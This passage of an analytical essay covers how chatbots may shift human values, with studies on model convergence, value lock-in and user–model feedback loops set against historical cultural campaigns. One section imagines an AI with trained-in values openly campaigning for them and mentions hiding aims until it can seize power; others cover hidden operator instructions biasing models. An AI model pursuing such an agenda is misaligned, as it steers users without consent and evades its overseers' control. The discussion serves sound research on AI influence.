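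Nobody has measured that correlation for values, and studies of whether models write alike disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave many models 100 open-ended requests and found that different models' answers were 71% to 82% similar on average. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that any two answers to the same request will look alike. It found that 20% to 32% of answers expressing different ideas still scored above 0.8 for similarity, the level the earlier study treated as convergence. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) partly meets this objection by comparing models with people. Answers from different models scored 0.75 for similarity and answers from different people about 0.66, so models seem more alike than people, though not by a huge margin.

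Models can use similar wording without expressing similar values, but some studies have tested values directly. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two questionnaires on morals and values to ten Chinese and ten American models. All twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese made little difference. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) concludes instead that models reflect the values of their creators. However, its scores for long-term thinking place the American model Llama close to China's DeepSeek, and GPT close to China's Qwen, so those scores do not divide neatly by country.

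One advantage of a shared source is that its owner can correct it everywhere at once, though the owner can add a biasing instruction as easily as delete one. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a feature of the social network X in which Grok explains other people's posts. On 78 posts about abortion, Grok backed up pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The researchers traced this to one guideline in X's instructions, which told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives. Without it, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

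The worked model assumes that the chatbot's view stays at 4 for decades, which is a strong assumption about products that companies replace every few months. If each new version leaned in an unrelated direction, their influences would partly cancel over the years, as the teachers' influences do across the country.

### Bias that spreads between people

People also pass influence on to one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models to improve people's posts on contested topics while keeping their meaning. Models from different companies shifted the posts in largely similar directions, for example towards feminism and against atheism. The researchers then calculated what would happen if such a model edited the posts people read from one another.

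In their calculation, each person's opinion is a weighted average of what they originally thought, with weight *s* for stubbornness, and what they read from others. The AI moves every post a share *c* of the way towards its own neutral point. When everyone is equally stubborn and influence between people is balanced, the long-run shift in average opinion is the shift from a single round of editing multiplied by

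(1 − s) ÷ (s + (1 − s)c)

Suppose average support for a policy is 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, the AI's neutral point is 0.80, and *c* is 0.1. One round of editing shifts the posts by 0.04. If *s* is 0.3, the multiplier is about 1.9 and average support settles at 0.48. If *s* is 0.1, the multiplier is about 4.7 and average support settles at 0.59. The shift grows because each reader is slightly persuaded and writes a slightly different post, which the AI then edits too.

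In a simulation on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with 60% of them assumed to use the AI, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. That figure comes from the combination of settings most favourable to a large shift, and nobody measured how stubborn these users were. The basic version also assumes that users never learn to discount polished posts. Still, in both this simulation and the worked model, a counter-pull limits an influence without making it harmless. For example, if a chatbot closes 2% of the gap in the first year and 25% in the long run, its long-run effect is 12.5 times its first-year effect.

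### Assistants that hold people to their past

A personal assistant might influence people differently, by learning what they value and reflecting it back to them. In a Google DeepMind study, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulated 1,000 people, each with such an assistant. Sixty numbers represent each person's values. At every step, people change their values a little at random, move towards their friends' values, learn from their circumstances, and move towards the assistant's picture of them. The assistant updates that picture gradually, so the picture always lags behind the person. The circumstances also drift, sometimes with sudden shocks, and the values that suit them best change too.

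When circumstances drift steadily, people's values lag behind them by

(1 + p/u) ÷ w

steps, where *p* is the assistant's pull, *u* is how fast it updates its picture and *w* is how fast people learn from their circumstances. With the simulation's usual settings (*p* = *u* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 if the assistant has no pull. If *p* rises to 0.5, the lag is 120. After a shock, people with strongly influential assistants also take much longer to recover. They have little reason to stop using the assistant, because it still agrees with them.

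Tomašev and colleagues call the result *value lock-in*. It gets worse if institutions adapt to what people currently value, because people held to their past values then slow down the institutions, and their circumstances change more slowly too. The paper calls this "double stagnation". If institutions adapt as fast as people learn, circumstances change at half the pace they otherwise would. Assistants at the usual settings reduce that from a half to a third.

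An extension of the model adds fixed values chosen by a developer. Two groups live in circumstances that suit values of +1 and −1, and the developer's values lie at 0. If the groups do not influence each other, each one settles at

w ÷ (w + pull towards the developer's values)

This is the worked model again, with learning from circumstances as the counter-pull. If the two forces are equal, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5. The average has not moved, but the difference between the groups has halved.

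"Lag" sounds like a fault because the simulation treats the values that suit current circumstances as the right ones. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that circumstances can also get worse, for instance if human rights erode, and that an assistant that holds people to their earlier values might then protect them. Whether the lag is harmful therefore depends on a judgement from outside the simulation. The simulation also has no births or deaths, so it can describe change only within one generation, and its steps do not correspond to months or years.

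### Feedback between users and retrained models

Developers retrain models partly on what users write and prefer, so a chatbot's views and its users' views can move towards each other. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could make people more certain without giving them new evidence. For example, someone might tell a chatbot that children owe their parents very little, and the next version might learn this from them and from others who say the same. When that version repeats the view, the person may take it as independent confirmation, although it came partly from them.

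Qiu and colleagues prove a result about a simpler case, in which a group of people and one AI estimate an unknown number from noisy evidence. Let *n* be the number of people, *x* the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated belief, and *y* the weight that each person gives to the AI's. If *nxy* is at most 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, they become ever more confident in a false answer. With 100 people, weights of only 0.1 each are enough to reach the threshold.

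For large populations, the result depends on how *x* changes as *n* grows. If the AI averages its users, each of 100 people counts for a hundredth, so *nx* is 1. The threshold is then crossed only if people trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that trust in each person tends to shrink as groups grow. Their theorem is also about questions with a true answer, and the question of what children owe their parents may not have one, so only the double counting carries over to values.

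Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in about 838,000 conversations with GPT models over a year. Among ideas related to morality, politics or religion, variety in users' messages fell over time for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward after each of three model updates. Among the heaviest users, followed individually, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. An update can also change what people use a chatbot for, which could affect variety. The researchers call their evidence early-stage.

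A similar loop could affect the quality of AI systems. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) model a population in which each person gains by using AI, but the work they produce with it degrades the systems later trained on that work. As with the families who gave up Hokkien, everyone can choose sensibly and still end up worse off.

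### AI agents as stand-ins for people

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. In each round, an "authority" played by the same model read and summarised all their opinions, and the agents then revised their own. On all four topics, the agents' opinions ended up clustered near one end of the scale. On one topic, the average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9. The agents may not behave like people, which limits what the result shows about human populations.

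Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, give good reason to doubt that AI agents express the values they are assigned. They built about 1,200 agents with the backgrounds and values of real World Values Survey respondents and had them discuss topics such as pensions and farming. In the first two conversations, only 44% of the agents running on GPT-4o clearly expressed their assigned values, as did 45% of those on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32% of those on the smaller Gemma 4. Only 2% to 6% then drifted as the conversations continued.

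Agents with middling positions on both of the survey's main dimensions declined most, from about 20% of the population at the start to between 7% and 13% by the end. Removing realistic background details, such as age and religion, raised the share of GPT-4o agents that expressed their assigned values to 71% in a smaller test. The percentages are rough because another AI model judged which values the agents expressed.

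If a simulated society loses its moderates, we can't tell whether conversation polarised them or the model could never simulate moderates. The crowding near the ends of the scale in Qiu and colleagues' simulation could have either cause. The low rate of drift isn't reassuring either, because an agent that never took on its assigned values can't show how firmly a person would hold theirs. The assumptions in an equation-based model are at least explicit, whereas those in a simulation with AI agents include the agents' own leanings, which are hidden and may be the very thing under study.

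### Variation, transmission and selection

The models so far treat a value as a number that something pushes up or down. *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues) instead uses the theory of cultural evolution, in which a culture changes as people produce new ideas (variation), pass them on (transmission) and adopt some more than others (selection). AI can affect all three: image generators produce new combinations, chatbots teach people what earlier generations wrote, and recommender systems influence which ideas people meet.

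The framework's clearest example is the board game Go. Professional play had hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, when the AI system AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it estimated a human would make one time in 10,000. Human play then improved quickly. Professionals copied some of the machine's ideas and also developed moves that neither they nor the machine had played before. So contact with a machine can increase variety, which a model with a single pull towards one view leaves out. The framework does not predict which effect will be stronger, and its table of conjectures often lists opposite possibilities, such as amplifying existing biases or reducing them.

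*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) makes a more definite assumption, that AI narrows the variation in what people learn from one another, and simulates how this could slow cultural progress. The paper also assumes a single general AI system and acknowledges that its model lacks strong empirical support.

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether people keep using a strategy learned from machines after the machines are gone. In it, 1,155 people played a game in which the best strategy was to accept early losses for larger gains later. They played in groups of eight, arranged in 30 chains of "generations" in which each new group could learn from the previous one. In 15 chains, machines that had discovered the best strategy took three of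 the eight places in the first generation. People kept the strategy through all four later generations in nine of those chains and lost it in six. In the 15 chains without machines, only one person out of 600 discovered it.

People could see each player's score, and 87% chose to learn from the highest scorer, which made it easy for a good strategy to spread and survive. A chatbot's view of what children owe their parents has no such score, so people might adopt it because it suits them or because their friends have. Developers might keep it because users rate those answers highly. None of these reasons shows whether the view is a good one to hold.

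## What the historical features imply for AI systems

Seven features helped to separate the past campaigns that people accepted from the coercive ones, and several of these features work differently when the influence comes from an AI model. In the accepted campaigns, most people could keep their old ways at home without unbearable hardship. Judged only by that standard, today's AI systems look harmless, because nobody loses a job or a university place for ignoring a chatbot.

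### The seven features applied to AI

Exit is easy for an adult who uses a chatbot at home. It is harder when a school sets homework through a chatbot, an employer expects staff to draft everything with one, or a benefits office answers questions only through one. Similarly, Norway didn't force teachers to take its pay rise, but those who came to depend on it had a strong reason to enforce the policy. People who stop using AI, or never start, can still be influenced by it through people who do. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) uses "delegation" for cases where people act on a model's answer with little checking or thought of their own. The paper notes that most studies so far measure willingness or self-reported use, so we don't know how many people already depend on AI in this way.

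A chatbot can reach children at home, without anyone taking them away from their parents, and parents who might notice a new textbook usually can't hear the conversation. In Bisin and Verdier's model, parents put more effort into passing on a value when it is under pressure, but they are unlikely to do so if they don't know about the pressure. Chatbots could also discourage children from using their home language, though more mildly than punishment did. If a chatbot works much better in Norwegian than in Northern Sámi, a Sámi-speaking teenager has a reason to switch languages whenever they need help, even though nobody has forbidden them to use Sámi.

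Convenient AI advice could displace older advisers without any ban, much as Hokkien faded from Singapore's homes. Someone who asks a chatbot how to handle a family quarrel may stop asking an aunt, even though the chatbot seems only to add a source of advice.

Openness is a different kind of problem for AI systems. The officials who ran the old campaigns knew what they wanted people to become, and could admit it or hide it. An AI developer can publish every rule it has written and still not know that its model treats duties to parents as optional. Users may know even less. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public set of rules for how its models should behave, lets companies that build products on those models instruct them to take sides. In one example, a company has told the model to oppose affirmative action, so the model argues against the policy when a user asks for its view. OpenAI notes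 that the user may not know that anyone changed the default.

Users' ratings affect how developers train later models, which gives users more influence than Sámi parents had over Norwegian schools. But each rating judges one answer, and nobody asks users whether they want the values that millions of ratings together produce. Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave higher-than-average approval to conversations that risked weakening their judgement. The company still makes the final decisions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the rules and boundaries within which developers and users direct the model.

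Rival sources of influence survive because chatbots don't close churches or ban newspapers. But these sources may become less independent if priests and journalists use the same few models to draft their sermons and columns.

A model's behavior is easier to reverse than a law, because a company can change the model's instructions within hours once someone notices a problem. The effects on people may last much longer, since correcting the model doesn't teach a generation the habits it never learned.

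### Where the comparison with history fails

Being able to keep old ways at home protected people because the state had less influence there. Javanese families could speak Javanese at dinner whatever the schools taught. People often use chatbots at home, so being at home no longer protects them from a chatbot's influence.

AI's influence is also hard to see. We know from arrests and protests that many Turks rejected the Turkish-language call to prayer. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno contrast print, which changed opinion over generations and left a partial record, with AI, which could change it within years or months through mostly private conversations. A population that would have objected to AI's influence if it had known about it could look the same as one that accepted it. So the absence of protest is even weaker evidence of acceptance for AI than it was for state campaigns.

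Personalised answers also make it harder for people to respond together. People in Alsace defended their regional identity by founding organisations, but it would be much harder to organise against a tendency that appears only in the average of many private answers.

Companies also want different things from people than states did. Norway wanted Norwegian speakers, while a company mostly wants customers, and its model may favour whatever keeps them. Bocconi University asks whether a company that earns money from advertising has an interest in showing us the best restaurant or the one that paid the most. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a further danger, "value collapse", in which people drift from what they cared about towards something narrower that is easy to optimise. Someone who wanted to enjoy being active, for example, might end up caring only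 about a step count. But a commercial motive can be safer than a national one, because a company has no obvious reason to make its users ashamed of their grandparents' language.

The most important difference is that the influence may be unintended. According to Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, models carry values that users did not choose, and users who take the answers for neutral information may adopt those values without knowing it. The two researchers see no clear precedent for a few developers affecting whole populations in this way. That may be too strong, since film and television also spread values from a few places. But because the influence may be unintended, asking what a developer intended will often reveal little. It is more useful to ask what the developer knew and what it could have changed.

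### Three cases

The table applies the features to three imagined cases, the second of which builds on a real school programme.

| Feature | Writing assistant that flattens regional idiom | State AI tutor with hidden instructions on identity | Model that openly argues for its own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | Easy, unless an employer requires the tool | Hard, because schoolwork depends on it | Easy, unless people need the model for other things |
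| Children and families | Mainly adults | Children, usually without their parents | Depends on who may use it |
| Additive or subtractive | Replaces regional words | Crowds out minority identity | Adds a view |
| Openness | The company doesn't know of the effect at first | Hidden | Open |
| Voice | Complaints and ratings | Parents can't see what to object to | Users can argue back but can't vote |
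| Rival sources | Survive in speech | Survive if schools keep other books | Survive |
| Reversibility | High at first | Low for pupils who have left school | High at first, lower once the view has spread |

In Scotland, people use "outwith" where other English speakers say "outside". Suppose a writing assistant marks "outwith" as an error because it is rare in the model's training text. Office workers in Glasgow accept the correction, and after ten years few of them write the word. This is drift, not cultural engineering, because nobody set out to change how Scots write. It also seems legitimate at the start, since users can see each suggestion and reject it.

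The judgement changes once the company learns what is happening. A setting for Scottish English would take little work and would impose nothing on people who prefer "outside". A company that knew this and did nothing would struggle to justify itself to its users in Glasgow, though the wrong would be far smaller than anything Norway did in Kvænangen. The wrong would be more serious if employers required the tool and counted its corrections as their employees' mistakes.

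For the second case, we can start from a plan that El Salvador's government and xAI announced in December 2025. Within two years, Grok would tutor more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools, adapting to each child. The stated purpose was better teaching, not national identity. But suppose a government told such a tutor to build national pride, and a pupil asked about 1932, when El Salvador's army killed thousands of people, most of them Indigenous, after an uprising. Many survivors stopped speaking their language, Nawat, in public. The tutor could explain this honestly and ask what the country should learn from it, as a good history teacher would. Or it could follow a hidden instruction to play down the massacre and encourage Indigenous pupils to think of themselves only as Salvadoran.

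The open version can be legitimate on roughly the same terms as a textbook. Parents would have to be able to read the government's instructions and try the tutor themselves, and pupils would have to be able to disagree with it without losing marks. The hidden version is illegitimate, even if pupils enjoy it and it teaches them mathematics well, because it uses compulsory schooling to change children's identity and conceals that aim from the families who could object. It might also work, since new politics textbooks in China measurably changed students' views.

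A developer's published rules might not prevent this. OpenAI says that adapting ChatGPT to a country must not override the company's main rules, except to comply with the law. It encourages organisations that build on its models to follow the same principle but does not require them to. A government could therefore avoid the restriction by building its own tutor on OpenAI's models, or by passing a law that requires the changes it wants. OpenAI also promises not to allow its models to be used for large-scale manipulation, including in products that others build. Much would depend on whether the company counted a patriotic tutor as manipulation and was willing to lose a government as a customer.

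In the third case, an AI with unusual values argues for them openly. It might get more of what it wants this way than by hiding its aims until it can seize power, because shifting human values a little is much easier than controlling the world. People who fear an AI takeover usually imagine the hidden strategy. Some writers call the open one partial value takeover. For example, training might leave a model with a strong preference for quiet. The model might then publish essays against background music, make videos about silent towns, and give its reasons to anyone who asks.

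A person who did this would do nothing wrong. Readers know what the model is arguing for and can compare its reasons with their own experience, which helps answer Williams's worry about acceptance that power itself has produced. But open persuasion can still be powerful, as the open conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment showed. Unlike any human essayist, a model can also hold millions of conversations at once and be the adviser all those readers consult about their taxes.

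Whether a model's campaign is legitimate therefore depends on the setting. If people seek out the model knowing which values it promotes, as they might choose a newspaper columnist, the campaign seems legitimate even if it succeeds. If users come for advice about renting a flat and the model keeps steering them towards quieter districts, it exploits trust it gained by being useful for something else.

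OpenAI's 2025 rules forbid both, since a model may not "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own". The company revised its rules in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new passage according to which a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides" what "future society should choose". That reasoning does not clearly apply to a model that argues in public. A more practical reason for a strict rule is that developers can't yet reliably tell whether a model that openly promotes one aim is also quietly promoting another.

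### When a company knows about drift and leaves it alone

A company that discovers drift and does nothing is still contributing to it, because it keeps supplying the model. Whether it is steering users depends on its reasons. It is steering if it lets its chatbot keep weakening users' sense of family duty because those users stay longer. If it leaves the shift alone because its staff honestly disagree about whether the change is bad, it isn't steering, but it still has a duty to tell users about the shift, because they can't correct a change they don't know about.

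A company could also turn an accident into a policy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that if training teaches a model behavior that conflicts with the rules, the company treats this as a serious bug and changes either the model or the rules. Changing the rules is often sensible, because experience may show that a rule was bad. But if the accident is a slow shift in users' values, changing the rules to match it would make the shift company policy. Publishing the new rule would at least give outsiders a chance to object.

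A company could avoid all of this by never measuring how its model affects people's values, because it could then truthfully say that it doesn't know. Its responsibility therefore has to begin earlier, with a duty to check for such effects, much as a drug company has to look for side effects. It doesn't have to reverse every shift it finds. Pushing users back towards their old view of family duty would also be steering, whereas telling them about the model's tendency and letting them adjust it would leave the decision with them.

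### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Developers have made the most progress on publishing the values they intend their models to have. OpenAI first released its Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic describes the character and conduct it wants from its model in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). *Claude's new constitution* explains that publication lets people see which of a model's behaviours the company intended.

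Published values are a company's promises, though, and do not measure what its models do. OpenAI calls its rules a target that its models do not yet fully meet, and says the rules usually describe behaviour up to three months ahead. It has released tests of how well its models comply, but even perfect compliance would not show how the answers affect people. A company can also change its published values in a later version. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" as a default. By October 2025, the rules said that a model should argue for taxes if a user who opposes them asks it to change their mind. This revision was reasonable, since the user has asked to be persuaded.

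General wording can also be interpreted in many ways. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. "Be helpful" could mean giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the concepts. They also worry that political groups could easily use slogans to capture principles written as plain text. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

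A ban on hidden aims would cover the secretly patriotic tutor and an instruction like the one that made Grok talk about South Africa. The European Union already forbids some manipulation by AI, but only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely. A ban on hidden aims wouldn't cover the writing assistant, because nobody had an aim to hide. It would also be hard to enforce against an aim that arose in training, since no document or official could reveal it.

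Long-term audits could detect effects that nobody intended. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno call for research that follows whole populations over time. But people's conversations with AI systems are often intimate, and Tech Policy Press' *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?* warns that checking them for a range of perspectives would create massive privacy problems for regulators. Audits are also slow, so the results of a ten-year study would describe models that companies had already replaced many times.

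Companies could get part of the answer sooner by giving a new version to a randomly chosen group of consenting users first, while the other consenting users keep the old one. They could then survey the values of both groups without reading anyone's conversations. This would provide the comparison group that studies of ordinary use lack, but it would miss any leaning the two versions shared because it would measure only the difference between them.

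With several independent models, each model's leanings would matter less. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno suggest that models from different cultures, more varied prompts and people's own distrust of algorithms might also keep advice from converging. But models with different owners may still lean the same way, as Haslett and colleagues found with Chinese and American ones. If models did differ, people might choose the ones that already agreed with them. A country's values could then stay varied while its citizens heard fewer challenges to their own.

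Children have the strongest claim to protection, because they are still forming the views they would need to judge an influence. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out principles for giving users aged 13 to 17 a safe and age-appropriate experience. A chatbot could be safe and age-appropriate and still favor the same view of family duty in every answer for four years. Letting parents read the conversations would help them notice this bias, but it would also expose a teenager who is gay or is losing faith in the family's religion. Schools that use AI tutors may do better to show parents the tutor's instructions and let them test its answers, while keeping each child's questions private.

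Public input would give people more voice. Edelman and colleagues describe a method for gathering it that Klingefjord and colleagues developed. An AI interviewer asks people how ChatGPT should respond in a difficult case, such as a Christian girl considering an abortion, and what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Someone who began by quoting the Bible might say that the girl should be able to talk to mentors with more experience of life. Participants then judge which of two values drawn from these interviews would be wiser to follow in that situation, and an algorithm combines their judgements to find the values that people consider wisest.

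In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value did not win, which is impressive for a question about abortion. But Americans can't speak for users elsewhere, and a model that conducts the interviews may influence the values it collects. OpenAI identified a similar problem when it compared the public's rankings of answers with those of a model applying OpenAI's rules. The rankings mostly agreed, but the company warned that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Public input also needs limits on what a majority can decide, because a minority can lose every vote, as the Sámi did in Norway.

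### If no default is neutral

Some people will object that these safeguards assume AI could be neutral, when every answer favours some values over others. Many users do want neutrality. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers from an existing survey that asked 1,500 people in 75 countries how an AI should behave. It found that 18% opposed AI that is biased or tries to influence users, while only 12 people wanted AI to have influence.

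The question did not mention influence, so these people raised the subject themselves. Most of the other 82% wrote about something else, in answers that averaged 40 words, so their silence on influence does not mean they approved of it. The exact figure is uncertain because the respondents were English-speaking online workers and two people who coded a sample of the answers agreed only moderately.

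The respondents gave two main reasons for opposing influence. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others wanted an impartial AI. But they disagreed about what would count as impartial. Some complained about a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and others about a "woke/liberal" one, so no single default could satisfy both groups.

OpenAI's 2025 rules have the same difficulty. Under these rules, a model should present different views on most moral questions without taking a side, but state clearly that slavery is wrong. If a user asks whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day, an approved answer begins with "Absolutely!", while a reply that dwells on the country's injustices breaks the rules. A critic of nationalism would say the approved answer takes a side. Refusing to discuss a polarising topic doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the rules class that refusal as "itself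 a form of agenda".

The objection is correct that no default is neutral, but some defaults are easier to justify than others. States also have to choose which languages they work in, and Kymlicka responded by asking whether minorities can have their own institutions. For AI, we can ask whether people can see the default, dispute it and replace it. A Kurdish family that can choose a tutor in Kurdish is in a much better position than one that can't.

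### Protecting values without freezing them

Protecting people's values from AI could also prevent those values from changing. If a developer surveyed its users every year and retrained its model to reverse any shift in the average, it would be running a campaign for the values users held in the first year. Sweden's nomad schools tried to keep herders' children in their traditional way of life. The assistants in Tomašev and colleagues' simulation held people to their past values without anyone intending it. Some of today's values are also mistaken and not worth preserving.

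A safeguard should therefore not treat every change in values as damage. Suppose a young woman's family expects her to marry a man they have chosen. A chatbot tells her that the law allows her to refuse. She talks it over with a cousin and a teacher, and decides that the choice should be hers. Her values have moved away from her family's, partly because of AI, but it would be wrong to call this damage or to design a model to prevent it.

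To distinguish such changes from harmful drift, Edelman and colleagues suggest that a new value may count as an improvement if the person who holds it sees it as correcting an error or omission in the old one. The young woman could say that she had been wrong to believe she had no choice. Someone who has come to care less about their parents after years of agreeable advice might not be able to say what was wrong with their earlier view. But people are good at inventing reasons afterwards, so researchers would have to ask about their values and reasons before the influence began as well as later.
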